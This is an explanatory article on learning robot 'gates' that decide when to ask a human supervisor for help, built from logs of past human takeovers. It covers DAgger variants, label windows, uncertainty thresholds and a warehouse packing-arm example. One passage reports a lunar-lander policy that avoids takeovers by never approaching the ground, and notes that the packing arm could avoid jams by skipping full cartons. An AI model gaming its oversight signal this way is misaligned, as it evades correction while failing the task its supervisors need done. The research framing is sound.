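# Learning when a robot should ask for help from records of past human takeovers

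## What a robot learns from the times people took over

In interactive robot learning, a person supervises a robot while it practises a task and takes control when something goes wrong. The robot runs a policy, a learned program that maps its observations to its next action. A takeover, which many papers call an intervention, is a period when the human has control in place of the policy. The system usually logs the whole session in a takeover record, which includes the observations, the actions and who was in control at each moment. Engineers use these records to improve the policy. They can also use them to build a gate, a rule for deciding at each moment whether the robot carries on or a human takes control, so that nobody has to watch the robot all the time.

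Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse picks items off a conveyor and packs them into cartons. For some months an operator has watched it through cameras and taken over by joystick hundreds of times, nearly always because an item had jammed against the edge of a carton or the gripper had dropped something. Then a worker reaches into a carton to straighten a label while the arm is moving. Nobody has ever taken over for that reason. Would a gate built from records of jams and drops hand over control? The case for trusting such gates without a person watching depends largely on the answer.

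### Why copying people is not enough

The simplest way to give the arm a policy is behavioural cloning. A person steers the arm through the task many times, and an engineer trains a model on the pairs of observation and action until it outputs roughly what the person would have done. This is ordinary supervised learning, as in training a classifier on labelled photographs, except that the model's outputs determine its next observations.

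Suppose the cloned policy sets a bottle down two centimetres too far to the left. The person never did that, so no demonstration shows a carton with a bottle there. The policy now has to act on an image unlike its training data, which makes a second error more likely, and a second error takes it even further from that data. This difference between the situations a robot meets in use and those in its training data is called distribution shift, and here the robot's own errors cause it.

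Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the chance that the policy departs from the expert's choice at a step, measured in the situations the expert visits. If no step can cost more than 1, the policy's total cost J(π) obeys

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε,

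where J(π\*) is the expert's own cost. The square has a simple origin. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε each time, and it may spoil every step that remains, of which there are up to T. For a packing cycle of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows 10 steps' worth of extra cost. If mistakes stayed where they happened, the figure would be 0.1.

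That result suits problems with a few discrete actions, but robot arms move continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions a policy's error in execution can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. Their proof applies to fairly simple policies that are smooth and react only to the present state. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, as many current robots do, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can policies trained on demonstrations that are varied enough.

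Researchers are less sure how much compounding errors matter in practice. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked why robot policies often do better when they carry out several actions before looking again. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, they found that limiting compounding errors, the usual explanation, mattered much less than the human demonstrators' use of memory. Demonstrators draw on what they remember doing earlier, which a policy that sees only the last frame or two cannot copy.

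The standard remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the bound. It runs in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy drive, in early rounds perhaps sharing control with the expert, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would have taken.
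4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The operator of the packing arm would now supply a label for the carton with the misplaced bottle. With enough rounds, the extra cost falls from T²ε to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on the states the robot itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the expert could not recover, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. DAgger also collects labels only for states the robot reaches during training, so if nobody put a hand in a carton during those rounds, the data contain no label for that situation.

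People find DAgger awkward to work with. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that a driver who labels actions without controlling the car gets no feedback, because the car may never carry out those actions. If control switches back and forth between driver and policy, the steering seems to lag, and drivers change their behaviour to compensate. A half-trained policy is also controlling a real vehicle. The paper proposes letting the human take over whenever they judge it necessary and keep control until they choose to give it back. The human's actions are saved only during these takeovers. The takeovers in the packing arm's records work the same way.

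### Who decides when to hand over

Control is human-gated when the human watches and decides when to take over, and robot-gated when the robot decides when to ask for help and the human responds. Human gating requires constant attention, so one operator can't look after a large fleet. Robot gating frees the operator, but the robot may carry on where it needed help (a missed ask) or call where it would have managed alone (a needless ask). *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) states that continuous monitoring limits scale, but that without monitoring there is no reliable response to unfamiliar failures.

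In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) compared human gating with robot gating. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots that had to thread rings onto pegs. Under human gating, they watched all three robots and did nothing else, and the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. Under robot gating, they played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. SafeDAgger, an older gate that predicts how far the robot's action would differ from the human's, led to 22 takeovers per session and only 3.0 completed tasks. Its successor, LazyDAgger, matched human gating at 5.1 tasks. ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, reached 9.2 tasks with about eight takeovers. Whether robot gating did better than constant watching therefore depended on the gate, at least in a simulation, where nobody is hurt if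 a robot fails to ask for help.

Hoque and colleagues measure the load on the human as

B = C × (L + I).

C is the expected number of switches from robot to human control in an episode, L is the total delay from switching to the human and back in each takeover, and I is the expected number of actions the human performs per takeover. Times are in steps, with one action per step. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why the number of switches matters with a supervisor who gives 20 actions of help in total. Suppose the two delays add up to 30 steps, because the operator has to put down other work and look at what the arm is doing. Ten takeovers of two actions each then take C × (L + I) = 10 × (30 + 2) = 320 steps, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 2 × (30 + 10) = 80.

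The formula omits the time a human-gated operator spends watching and the harm caused by missed requests for help. A gate that never asks for help has a burden of zero, so ThriftyDAgger sets a limit on burden and, within that limit, tries to bring the policy as close to the human's behaviour as it can. The formula also omits the effect of repeated false calls on the person answering them. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) warns of alert fatigue when requests come too often and unrecoverable failures when they come too late.

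### Three questions a gate may answer

Anyone who trains a gate has to choose what it should predict. The literature offers three candidates, and papers do not always say which one they have in mind:

- Would a human step in here?
- Would the robot fail here?
- Would help improve the outcome?

In much of the packing arm's work the answers agree. They come apart in cases like these:

| Situation | Would a human step in? | Would the robot fail? | Would help improve the outcome? |
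|---|---|---|---|
| The arm halts for four seconds over a jumbled pile, then picks correctly | Probably | No | No, a takeover only loses time |
| The gripper moves smoothly but holds a glass jar by its loose lid | Probably not, since nothing looks wrong | Yes | Yes, if the call comes before the lift |
| A carton has slid under the conveyor, where the arm cannot reach | Yes | Yes | No, the joystick moves the same arm |
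| A worker's hand enters the carton | Yes, if anyone is watching | Perhaps not, as the item may still land in the box | Only if help arrives in time |

Takeover records are more direct evidence of whether a human would step in than of why. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) notes that much of the research on corrections starts from the correction itself and leaves aside why or when the person decided to make it. Some of the reasons depend on the operator. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for clear signs, such as the robot stopping, and one participant followed a timing rule, giving the robot a while to recover on its own. A gate trained on such records will learn the habits of the operators who produced them.

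In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined how closely people's takeovers track the robot's need for help. Eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task the researchers trained a strong reference policy and used its estimates to score how promising every situation and action was. The robot's actions scored almost the same at moments when people took over as at moments when they did not, but takeovers tended to follow a period in which the robot had stalled or slipped back. In 30.1% of takeovers the robot ended up further from the goal, and the human's action scored better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. These figures may somewhat understate how much the humans helped, because the reference policy can favour a different way of doing the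 task, such as grasping from the other side, and then score a sensible correction towards the human's own plan as a step backwards. Even so, a takeover is weak evidence that help was worth having at that moment.

Whether the robot would have failed is harder to tell from the records, because the takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done. Once the operator has freed a jammed item, nobody learns whether the arm would have freed it two seconds later. The answer also depends on what counts as failure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that ThriftyDAgger's estimate of risk concerns task success, not physical harm. In the last row of the table, a gate of that type could correctly predict that the item will reach the box and still let the arm strike the hand.

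Operators usually care most about whether help would improve the outcome. This is also the hardest thing to learn, because it requires comparing what happens with help and without it, and each record shows only one of these. Jiang and colleagues trained a model for an exploring robot to decide when to ask for help and to predict separately how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. To check that help made the difference, they replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with it. In a trial with 20 people supervising a real four-legged robot, 63% of the model's calls for help led to a takeover and measurable progress afterwards, compared with 47% for a fixed rule that called whenever the robot stopped or explored nothing new for some seconds. Research on classifiers studies a similar choice,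 called learning to defer, which trains a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to a human expert.

### What counts as a novel hazard

A novel hazard is a kind of danger that appears in none of the takeover records used to build the gate. A hand near moving machinery is a familiar danger in factories, but it is novel to a gate built from records of jams and drops. A danger can be novel even when the object involved appears often in the training data. If the packing arm's cameras filmed hands every day as workers loaded the conveyor at the edge of the picture, the data would contain many hands, all from moments when the operator saw no reason to act.

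A jam in a corner of the carton where no item has jammed before is also a distribution shift. But the records show what jams look like and that people step in for them, so the gate has to recognize a familiar problem in a new place. Gao and colleagues describe a robot benchmark, VIMA-Bench, that grades newness in four levels: new placements, new combinations, unseen objects and textures, and unseen tasks. The jam in a new corner belongs at the lowest level. The hand fits the scale badly, because the task is the same but the arm can now injure someone.

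A learned system can still fail on familiar problems. In another test that Gao and colleagues report, changing the camera's viewpoint cut the success rate of one robot policy, OpenVLA-OFT, from 95.3% to 16.8%, and a gate that relied on the same images might well miss an ordinary jam. The remedy is to collect examples of jams from more positions and angles, but no number of jams provides an example of a hand in danger. Whether a hazard is familiar or new is a matter of judgement, though. If the records include takeovers for a bare hand, a dangling sleeve might count as the same danger or as a new one, so anyone who claims that a gate copes with novel hazards needs to say which hazards they counted as new.

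The operator has time to deal with a jammed carton, but a moving arm may reach a hand in a fraction of a second. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) leaves rapid physical hazards to automatic local protection because people respond too slowly to many collisions. Gao and colleagues add that the robot needs a safe way to wait when a handover takes longer than the remaining margin of safety. The packing arm would therefore have to stop before calling the operator, because passing control to the joystick would take too long even if the gate recognised the hand.

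## Turning takeover records into training labels

A gate has to learn whether the robot needed help at each moment, but takeover records don't include that label. Engineers therefore add it afterwards, usually based on timing, by assuming that whatever the robot was doing just before a person stepped in was probably going wrong.

### Four labels for one run

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built this rule into Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot at work and the records of that work help to improve its policy. Sirius sorts every moment into one of four classes:

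- demonstration: a person steers the robot through the whole task, before the robot has tried it alone
- robot action: the policy is in control and no takeover is about to happen
- takeover: a person has stepped in and is steering
- pre-takeover: the policy is in control, but a person is about to step in

The log records who was in control, so the only labeling decision is how long before a takeover the pre-takeover class begins. Liu and colleagues started it 15 robot actions, or about two seconds, before the takeover because their operator took two seconds on average to react.

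Suppose the packing arm makes a 60-second run in which a box catches on the edge of the carton. The operator takes over at second 40 and gives control back at second 50. The labels depend on the window:

| Seconds | What happens | Label with a 2-second window | Label with an 8-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–32 | The arm picks up a box and carries it to the carton | Robot action | Robot action |
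| 32–34 | The arm lowers the box, still on course | Robot action | Pre-takeover |
| 34–38 | A corner catches on the carton and the arm keeps pressing | Robot action | Pre-takeover |
| 38–40 | The cardboard buckles | Pre-takeover | Pre-takeover |
| 40–50 | The operator lifts the box clear and sets it down | Takeover | Takeover |
| 50–60 | The arm returns to the conveyor | Robot action | Robot action |

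The original Sirius was human-gated and did not use such labels to predict when the robot should ask for help. Liu and colleagues left automatic monitoring to future work, and a runtime monitor and a version for fleets, Sirius-Fleet, came later. In the 2022 system the labels only set how much each moment counts when the policy learns to imitate the data. The weight of a class c is

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c),

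where P(c) is the share of the data that the class makes up and P\*(c) is the share the engineer wants it to have. Liu and colleagues set the desired share of takeovers to one half and that of pre-takeover moments to zero. Demonstrations kept their actual share, and robot actions got whatever was left.

Suppose the data are the 60-second run and one 40-second demonstration. With the two-second window, takeovers fill 10% of the 100 seconds, so each takeover moment gets a weight of 50/10 = 5. The demonstration keeps a weight of 1. Robot actions fill 48% of the data but get only the remaining 10% of the total weight, so each has a weight of about 0.21. The policy therefore still weakly imitates the four seconds of pressing on a caught box. With the eight-second window, those seconds get a weight of zero, but so do two seconds of correct lowering. When Liu and colleagues gave pre-takeover moments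 the same weight as ordinary robot actions, the policy's success rate fell in their simulated tasks.

A gate instead needs yes-or-no labels. The simplest conversion marks the moments before a takeover "ask" and the robot's other actions "carry on", and leaves out the time a person was steering. With a two-second window, the gate learns to ask for help when the cardboard buckles, but not while the arm is pressing on a caught corner. If the operator then needs three seconds to respond, the box is already crushed by the time they take over. With an eight-second window, the gate learns to ask as soon as the corner catches, but the window also marks two seconds of normal lowering "ask".

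A window that is too long does less harm than one that is too short when takeovers are rare and the robot passes through the same situations in many successful runs. The arm lowers a box in every cycle, so if one cycle in twenty ends in a takeover, 95% of the lowering moments still carry the right label. A well-trained gate would give lowering about a 5% chance of needing help, which is too low to trigger a call at most settings. But few ordinary runs contain a caught corner, so little else in the data corrects the "carry on" labels that a short window gives to caught corners. The long window's advantage shrinks when the policy is weak and needs constant takeovers.

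Sirius also saves memory by discarding the runs with the fewest takeovers first. With storage capped at 500 runs, this worked as well as keeping everything, or better, even though the cap left only 15% of the data in one task. This method would suit a gate badly, because a gate needs those uneventful runs as examples of when not to ask.

### When people step in

A fixed window works best if people react after about the same delay each time. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing two operators 100 videos of failed robot attempts, five times each, and having them mark when they would step in. More than half of the timings differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, which is longer than the Sirius window. Both operators were watching videos they had already seen, so their timing in live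 supervision is unlikely to be more consistent.

Zhang and colleagues penalize only the single step before a takeover instead of using the window. For each action, their method learns the spread of possible outcomes rather than one average, and the robot then prefers actions whose worse outcomes are least bad. In their simulated tests, people chose when to step in, so the irregular timing was real, but a trained program made the corrections. The method succeeded 94% of the time on a task of pushing boxes into place, well ahead of RLIF, an earlier method that trains a policy to avoid takeovers but treats every takeover as a precise signal.

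In the *Q-OIL* study, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people took over after progress stalled rather than after a single bad action. This held for every participant and task. They measured progress with V(s), their reference policy's estimate of how promising a situation s is, which rises as success comes closer. Progress over the last k steps is V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}).

They turned this into a model of when people take over:

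P(takeover at step t) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The parameter k is how far back the person looks, and δ is the least progress that satisfies them. α is the chance of a takeover when progress falls short of δ, and β is the chance when it does not. For the caught box, V might be 0.70 at second 34 and 0.68 at second 38. If k covers four seconds and δ is 0.01, the change of −0.02 is below δ and a takeover becomes likely, although no single push looked much worse than the one before. The researchers tried values of k from 1 to 32 steps and of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept one pair for all people and tasks.

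On held-out data, the progress model caught 61% of the takeover moments, and 17.5% of its flags were correct. A model that used only the latest action caught 45%, and 11% of its flags were correct. Flagging moments at random, at the rate people actually took over, gave 8% on both measures. The progress model is therefore about twice as precise as chance, but still far from usable for deciding when a robot should ask for help. In 10,000 moments, about 840 of them takeover moments, it would flag roughly 2,900, and about 510 of those flags would be correct.

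The other check tested the model in its intended role, standing in for people in simulated experiments. Four participants supervised six learning methods on two tasks, and the methods ranked in the same order by final success under the model's supervision as under the participants'. This result supports using the model to compare learning methods, but it provides little evidence about whether any particular takeover was needed.

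Two things limit how useful the study is for building a gate. The participants were briefed on how to intervene, and the paper describes them as stepping in when they judged the robot to be failing or making insufficient progress. If the briefing used similar words, it partly produced the link between takeovers and stalled progress. The model also requires V, which came from a policy trained to do the task well, and a team with such a policy has less need for a gate.

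*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, a much larger study, gives partial support. In it, 120 people watched a real robot arm place shapes into holes and could push it by hand at any time, which produced 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. A model that tracked seven features of the motion over time predicted corrections better than one that tracked only the efficiency of the path. The researchers conclude that people judge the course of a movement and not just its latest state, although both models had access to the history. Leaving out distance to the goal as a feature improved most of the predictions, which seems to count against the idea that a lack of progress triggers corrections. This result may still fit that idea, because a box that gets caught a centimetre from its place is close to the goal but making no progress.

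### How good the corrections are

Sirius gives takeovers extra weight on the assumption that people's actions are worth copying. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by scoring each action by how many steps were still needed after it, compared with the number needed after the best action. A score of 1 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeover actions 3.16. In 83% of takeovers, the robot moved towards the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, including the 30% in which it moved away from the goal. A person taking over has to start from the bad position the robot has got into, rather than the convenient one from which a demonstration begins.

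The early part of a takeover can be especially poor. Spencer and colleagues' *Expert Intervention Learning*, a forerunner of Sirius, accounts for this in its labels. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), it labels states "bad" from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the person gives control back. Most of the operator's ten seconds with the caught box would count as bad under this rule, because the box was still caught.

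*ROVE* (2026) divides takeovers of humanoid robots into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. The operator wears motion-capture equipment and has to match the robot's posture, so the adaptation stage contains hesitation and withdrawn hands. *ROVE* therefore places the penalty for failure at the end of this stage instead of at the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling isn't labelled as recovery. Imitating the takeovers directly, as HG-DAgger does, gave a hesitant policy that did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. The packing arm's operator probably fumbles less, because a joystick is simpler than a motion-capture suit, but in the worked example Sirius would still copy any fumbling at five times the normal weight.

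A gate that leaves out the time under human control avoids this problem, but it still depends on when the takeover began, and people often take over late.

### Late takeovers

Operators may step in late because they are distracted or because a small error isn't visible until it grows. Some see the error but wait to see whether the robot recovers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path until an expert takes control just in front of a tree. The robot learns from that record to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

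They also expect that as a policy improves, people will come to trust it and react later. The evidence on trust is mixed. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* reports earlier work by the same group in which people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot looked more competent.

To measure the harm done by late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size, using a program as the expert so that they could control when it stepped in. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. In their driving tests, widening the window to cover the delay by marking all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, because those steps included both good and bad actions.

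Their own method estimates which of the actions were at fault:

1. After a takeover, the expert rates how late it came on a scale of four. Level 1 is a minor mistake, level 2 a serious one that will soon cause a crash, level 3 an emergency, and level 4 a crash that has already happened or that the expert could not prevent.
2. The program cuts the records into stretches of 30 steps and pairs a stretch that ended in a takeover with one that did not. If the expert was at least as tolerant in the first case as in the second, the first stretch must contain more accumulated error.
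3. A model learns a cost for every action, such that the stretch with more error gets the higher total. If the totals are C₁ and C₂, the model's probability that the first stretch is worse is e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂). Totals of 3 and 1 give 88%.
4. As an anchor, the program adds random errors to the expert's own actions and trains the model to give each a cost equal to the size of the error.
5. The policy then learns to imitate the expert where the expert acted and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

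The comparisons can separate the two seconds of lowering from the four seconds of pressing. Both come before the takeover, but lowering also appears in many stretches that ended well, so it cannot explain the difference in outcome, and its penalty stays low.

With human experts supervising a simulated car on a motorway, the policy crashed or otherwise broke off the drive in 34% of tests, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for *Expert Intervention Learning*. The gap with HG-DAgger was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and at an intersection (40% against 45%), where the two completed about the same number of drives. When the researchers replaced the expert's rating with the level of tolerance they had asked the expert to aim for, the motorway figure rose from 34% to 58%.

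Zhu and colleagues use the learned cost to train a policy, not a gate. The learned cost could plausibly also replace the fixed window in a gate's labels, but operators would have to answer one extra question for each takeover. They can do this at the end of a shift, when they go back over the records.

### How much a supervisor's habits reveal

Some operators step in at the slightest deviation and others only to prevent an accident. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out what a robot can learn from each. They describe a habit as φ(s, a), the chance that the person steps in when the robot takes action a in situation s. They then consider all the ways of behaving that attract the fewest takeovers, and ask how much these differ in how well they do the task. In symbols, the gap is

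sup ⟨d − d′, r\*⟩,

where d and d′ are any two of those ways of behaving, each written as a list of how often it leads to every situation and action, and r\* is the true reward, which the robot does not know. The smaller the gap, the more informative the habit. If the person steps in at every departure from the best action, only the best behaviour avoids takeovers and the gap is zero. If the person objects to a single bad action in a single situation, almost anything else avoids takeovers, including many useless behaviours.

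A simulated lunar lander shows the difference. The supervisor stops the craft only when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF, which learns from takeovers alone, learns to avoid them by staying away from the ground, so the craft never lands. Similarly, the packing arm could avoid every takeover for jams by not putting boxes into nearly full cartons.

Pronovost and colleagues propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT, which penalises takeovers but also keeps the new policy π close to the one the robot started with, π₀. It maximises

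J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)) ) ].

The KL term measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the old policy's in a given situation. The weight ω is small, 0.001 for the lander, and γ is just below 1, which makes later steps count slightly less. The takeovers rule out some behaviour, and within what remains, the new policy stays close to the old one. Since the old policy had learned from demonstrations of landing, the new one still tries to land.

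Late takeovers had little effect on RIFT. In the lander test, it succeeded 99% of the time both with no delay and with a 32-step delay, while RLIF's success rate fell from 62% to 1%. Missed takeovers also had little effect. RIFT still landed 95% of the time when the supervisor had a 99% chance of not intervening at each step that warranted a takeover. Needless takeovers reduced success more, because each one ended the run and left no record of what would have followed. When they interrupted nearly every good run, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%.

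The supervisors in all these tests were programs, and training took 2.5 million steps. Over so many steps, even a 1% chance of being noticed adds up to a clear signal, but a human operator working for a few months may not provide one. RIFT also depends on what the starting policy can already do. It barely improved a policy that had been trained only to avoid takeovers and landed about half the time. For the packing arm, demonstrations of packing would fill many of the gaps that the takeovers leave, but they would not help with a worker's hand in the carton if no demonstration included one.

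### What the record leaves out

The largest gap in takeover records is the missing counterfactual, which is what the robot would have done if the person had not stepped in. Suppose the arm packs 1,000 boxes. The operator takes over on 100 of them, and 18 of the other 900 end up damaged. Working alone, the arm would have damaged at least those 18 and at most 118, so its true failure rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%. More records of the same kind would make these limits more precise but would not narrow the range between them. If the true rate is near the lower limit, a gate that copies the operator will mostly ask for help the robot doesn't need.

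The gap narrows only if someone sometimes lets the robot carry on. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes this in its instructions to operators. They steer the first three to five episodes in full. After that, when the robot goes badly off course, they let it explore within safety limits until time runs out. They steer a whole episode again only after five failures in a row. The episodes in which the robot is left to explore show what happens without help, but the Sirius rule doesn't work for them because it would label the robot's worst moments as ordinary robot actions. Anyone who labels a record therefore needs to know what instructions the operators had.

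Zhu and colleagues added runs with no supervisor, in which each crash automatically counts as level 4. This lowered the failure rate on the motorway from 50% to 34%. Crashes in a simulator do no harm, and crushing an occasional box may be acceptable to get the same information. But the arm can't be allowed to continue towards a person's hand, so for the most serious dangers, evidence of what would have happened without help has to come from engineering analysis or simulation, such as replaying a saved situation with and without help.

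Differences between supervisors also make the labels less certain. Liu and colleagues had one operator per task and warn that their results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk. A warehouse pools records from many shifts. If one operator reacts within a second and another needs four, no single window fits both. Operators may also disagree about what deserves a takeover. If half would step in and half would not, a gate trained on the pooled labels predicts about a 50% chance of a takeover, which matches neither group's judgement. If the log identifies the operator, an engineer can at least set separate windows and find the disagreements.

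The most misleading labels come from dangers that the person overlooked. The Sirius rule counts a moment as ordinary robot action if no takeover follows soon after, and *Expert Intervention Learning* likewise treats the absence of a takeover as a sign that the robot did well enough. Yet Zhu and colleagues saw their human experts fail to react in time on several occasions, even though supervising was their only job. If a worker reaches into the carton while the operator is looking at another screen, and the arm misses the hand by luck, several seconds of a hand beside a moving gripper are labelled "carry on", which trains the gate to ignore hands. Overlooked dangers can become more common once the robot chooses when to ask, because nobody may be watching the rest of the time.

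## Setting an uncertainty threshold from past takeovers

A gate can also use takeover records without a label for every moment. In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues recorded the policy's uncertainty each time the driver took control and used those values to estimate how much uncertainty is too much. This method doesn't require choosing a pre-takeover window. The gate also doesn't have to recognise any particular kind of danger, so in principle it could respond to a hand in the carton as readily as to a jam, provided the hand makes the policy uncertain.

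### Uncertainty as a stand-in for danger

The idea comes from Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*. They trained an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that learn the same task from the same demonstrations, and let the robot act only when it passed two tests:

- Discrepancy: the squared distance between the networks' average action and the expert's action is no more than a limit τ.
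- Doubt: the variance of the networks' actions is no more than a limit χ.

If either test fails, the expert acts. The discrepancy test needs the expert's action for comparison, so a robot working without a supervisor can use only the doubt test.

High doubt should be a sign of danger. The networks start from different random weights, and training makes their outputs agree where there are demonstrations to fit, but the outputs can differ elsewhere. High doubt should therefore mean that the demonstrations include few similar situations. Experts tend to keep away from danger, so a situation unlike their demonstrations is more likely to be close to it.

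Menda and colleagues checked the second step on a simulated pendulum with ten networks. They compared the two tests, setting each to let the robot act in the same share of all possible states. The doubt test let the robot act only near states in the data. The discrepancy test let it act in scattered states, some of them dangerous, where the networks happened to match the expert.

They acknowledge that the first step is weak because some tasks force the expert to pass close to danger repeatedly. The packing arm lowers every box within about a centimetre of the carton's edge, so its riskiest movement is also one of its most familiar. They also had no method for choosing the limits, and Kelly and colleagues used takeovers to develop one.

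### From a log of takeovers to a threshold

HG-DAgger computes doubt from the covariance matrix C of the networks' outputs for an observation o:

d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂.

The diagonal of C holds the variance of each output. The formula squares those variances, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose five networks each choose the packing arm's sideways and downward speed. For one image, they give sideways speeds of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 centimetres per second and downward speeds of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The variances are 0.8 and 0.4, so the doubt is √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.89. If all five networks gave the same speeds, the doubt would be zero, even if those speeds were wrong.

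Each time the driver took over, the program added the current doubt to a log. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of that log in time order. Some summaries wrongly describe it as the highest quarter, which would give a very different gate. Take eight takeovers with these doubts, from first to last:

0.90, 0.81, 0.72, 0.64, 0.55, 0.47, 0.42, 0.38.

The last quarter of the values is 0.42 and 0.38, so the threshold is their average, 0.40. Using the highest quarter, 0.90 and 0.81, would put the threshold at about 0.86, and the gate would have asked for help at only the first of the eight.

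The doubts fall because each round of training adds data and brings the networks' outputs closer together. Kelly and colleagues used the latest takeovers because the policy at that stage is most like the finished one, and they used a quarter of the log to avoid relying on too few takeovers. If the policy improves quickly, though, there are few late takeovers to average. The networks also train once more after the last entry, so none of the doubts in the log come from the finished policy. If that last round lowers doubt again, the threshold will be slightly too high.

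The threshold of 0.40 would have missed the last takeover in the log it was computed from, at 0.38. Any threshold set at the mean will miss some of the takeovers used to compute it, because at least one entry lies below the mean unless all are equal, and about half do if they are spread evenly around it. An engineer could put the threshold just below the lowest recent doubt, but the robot would then ask for help more often, and one takeover for a trivial reason could lower the threshold too far. Hoque and colleagues instead use a quantile, chosen to fit a budget of human help.

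The log also has no doubt values from normal operation, so the calculation ignores how often the gate would ask for help needlessly. If the packing arm's doubt stays around 0.45 during normal work, a threshold of 0.40 would make it call for help almost constantly. The program records doubt only when the person takes control, so if doubt rises while a box buckles, the threshold will be set too high and the gate will call too late, as it does when the pre-takeover window is too short.

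### What the driving tests measured

Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold on a simulated two-lane, one-way road, where the policy had to steer a car between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. The policy received seven numbers: the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed, its distances to the two edges of its lane, and its distance to the nearest car ahead in each lane.

They started the finished policy from states on either side of the threshold and let it drive. In every starting state, the car was moving at 4 to 5 metres per second, pointing up to 15 degrees off course, and less than 8 metres from the nearest car ahead in each lane. The states on both sides of the threshold therefore looked similar and were all awkward to drive from.

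| Doubt at the start | Collisions per 1,000 metres | Road departures per 1,000 metres | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the threshold (judged safe) | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 seconds |
| Above the threshold | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 seconds |

Collisions were about 12 times as frequent from starts above the threshold as from starts below it, and departures were about 20 times as frequent. This is good evidence that uncertainty was a sign of risk on this road, and that the threshold set from past takeovers was useful.

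A second test used a policy trained on a real car. For 40 random layouts of simulated obstacles, the researchers mapped where around the car the policy's uncertainty exceeded the threshold and compared the map with the locations of the obstacles and road edges. The learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. However, a modestly higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe.

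Neither test used the threshold to trigger handovers during driving. The policy kept driving however high its uncertainty was, so the results don't show how many collisions a handover would have prevented or how often the car would have asked for help on an ordinary drive. Kelly and colleagues left live use to future work and had in mind a switch to a more cautious automatic controller.

The obstacles were also of a kind included in the policy's training. New hazards did appear during the trials with the physical car, when pedestrians and other vehicles entered the test area and the researchers had to halt the run. Doubt could have been little use there, because it depends only on the seven numbers, and none of them describes a pedestrian. Unless a pedestrian happened to change one of those numbers, the networks would have received the same input as on an empty road and produced the same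 outputs.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

The packing arm works from camera images, so a hand would at least appear in its networks' input, but the networks might not disagree about it. Kelly and colleagues based their expectation on *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which tested networks trained on handwritten digits by showing them letters. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike digits and agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. The packing arm's networks might likewise agree about a hand in a brown work glove because it looks like a cardboard flap.

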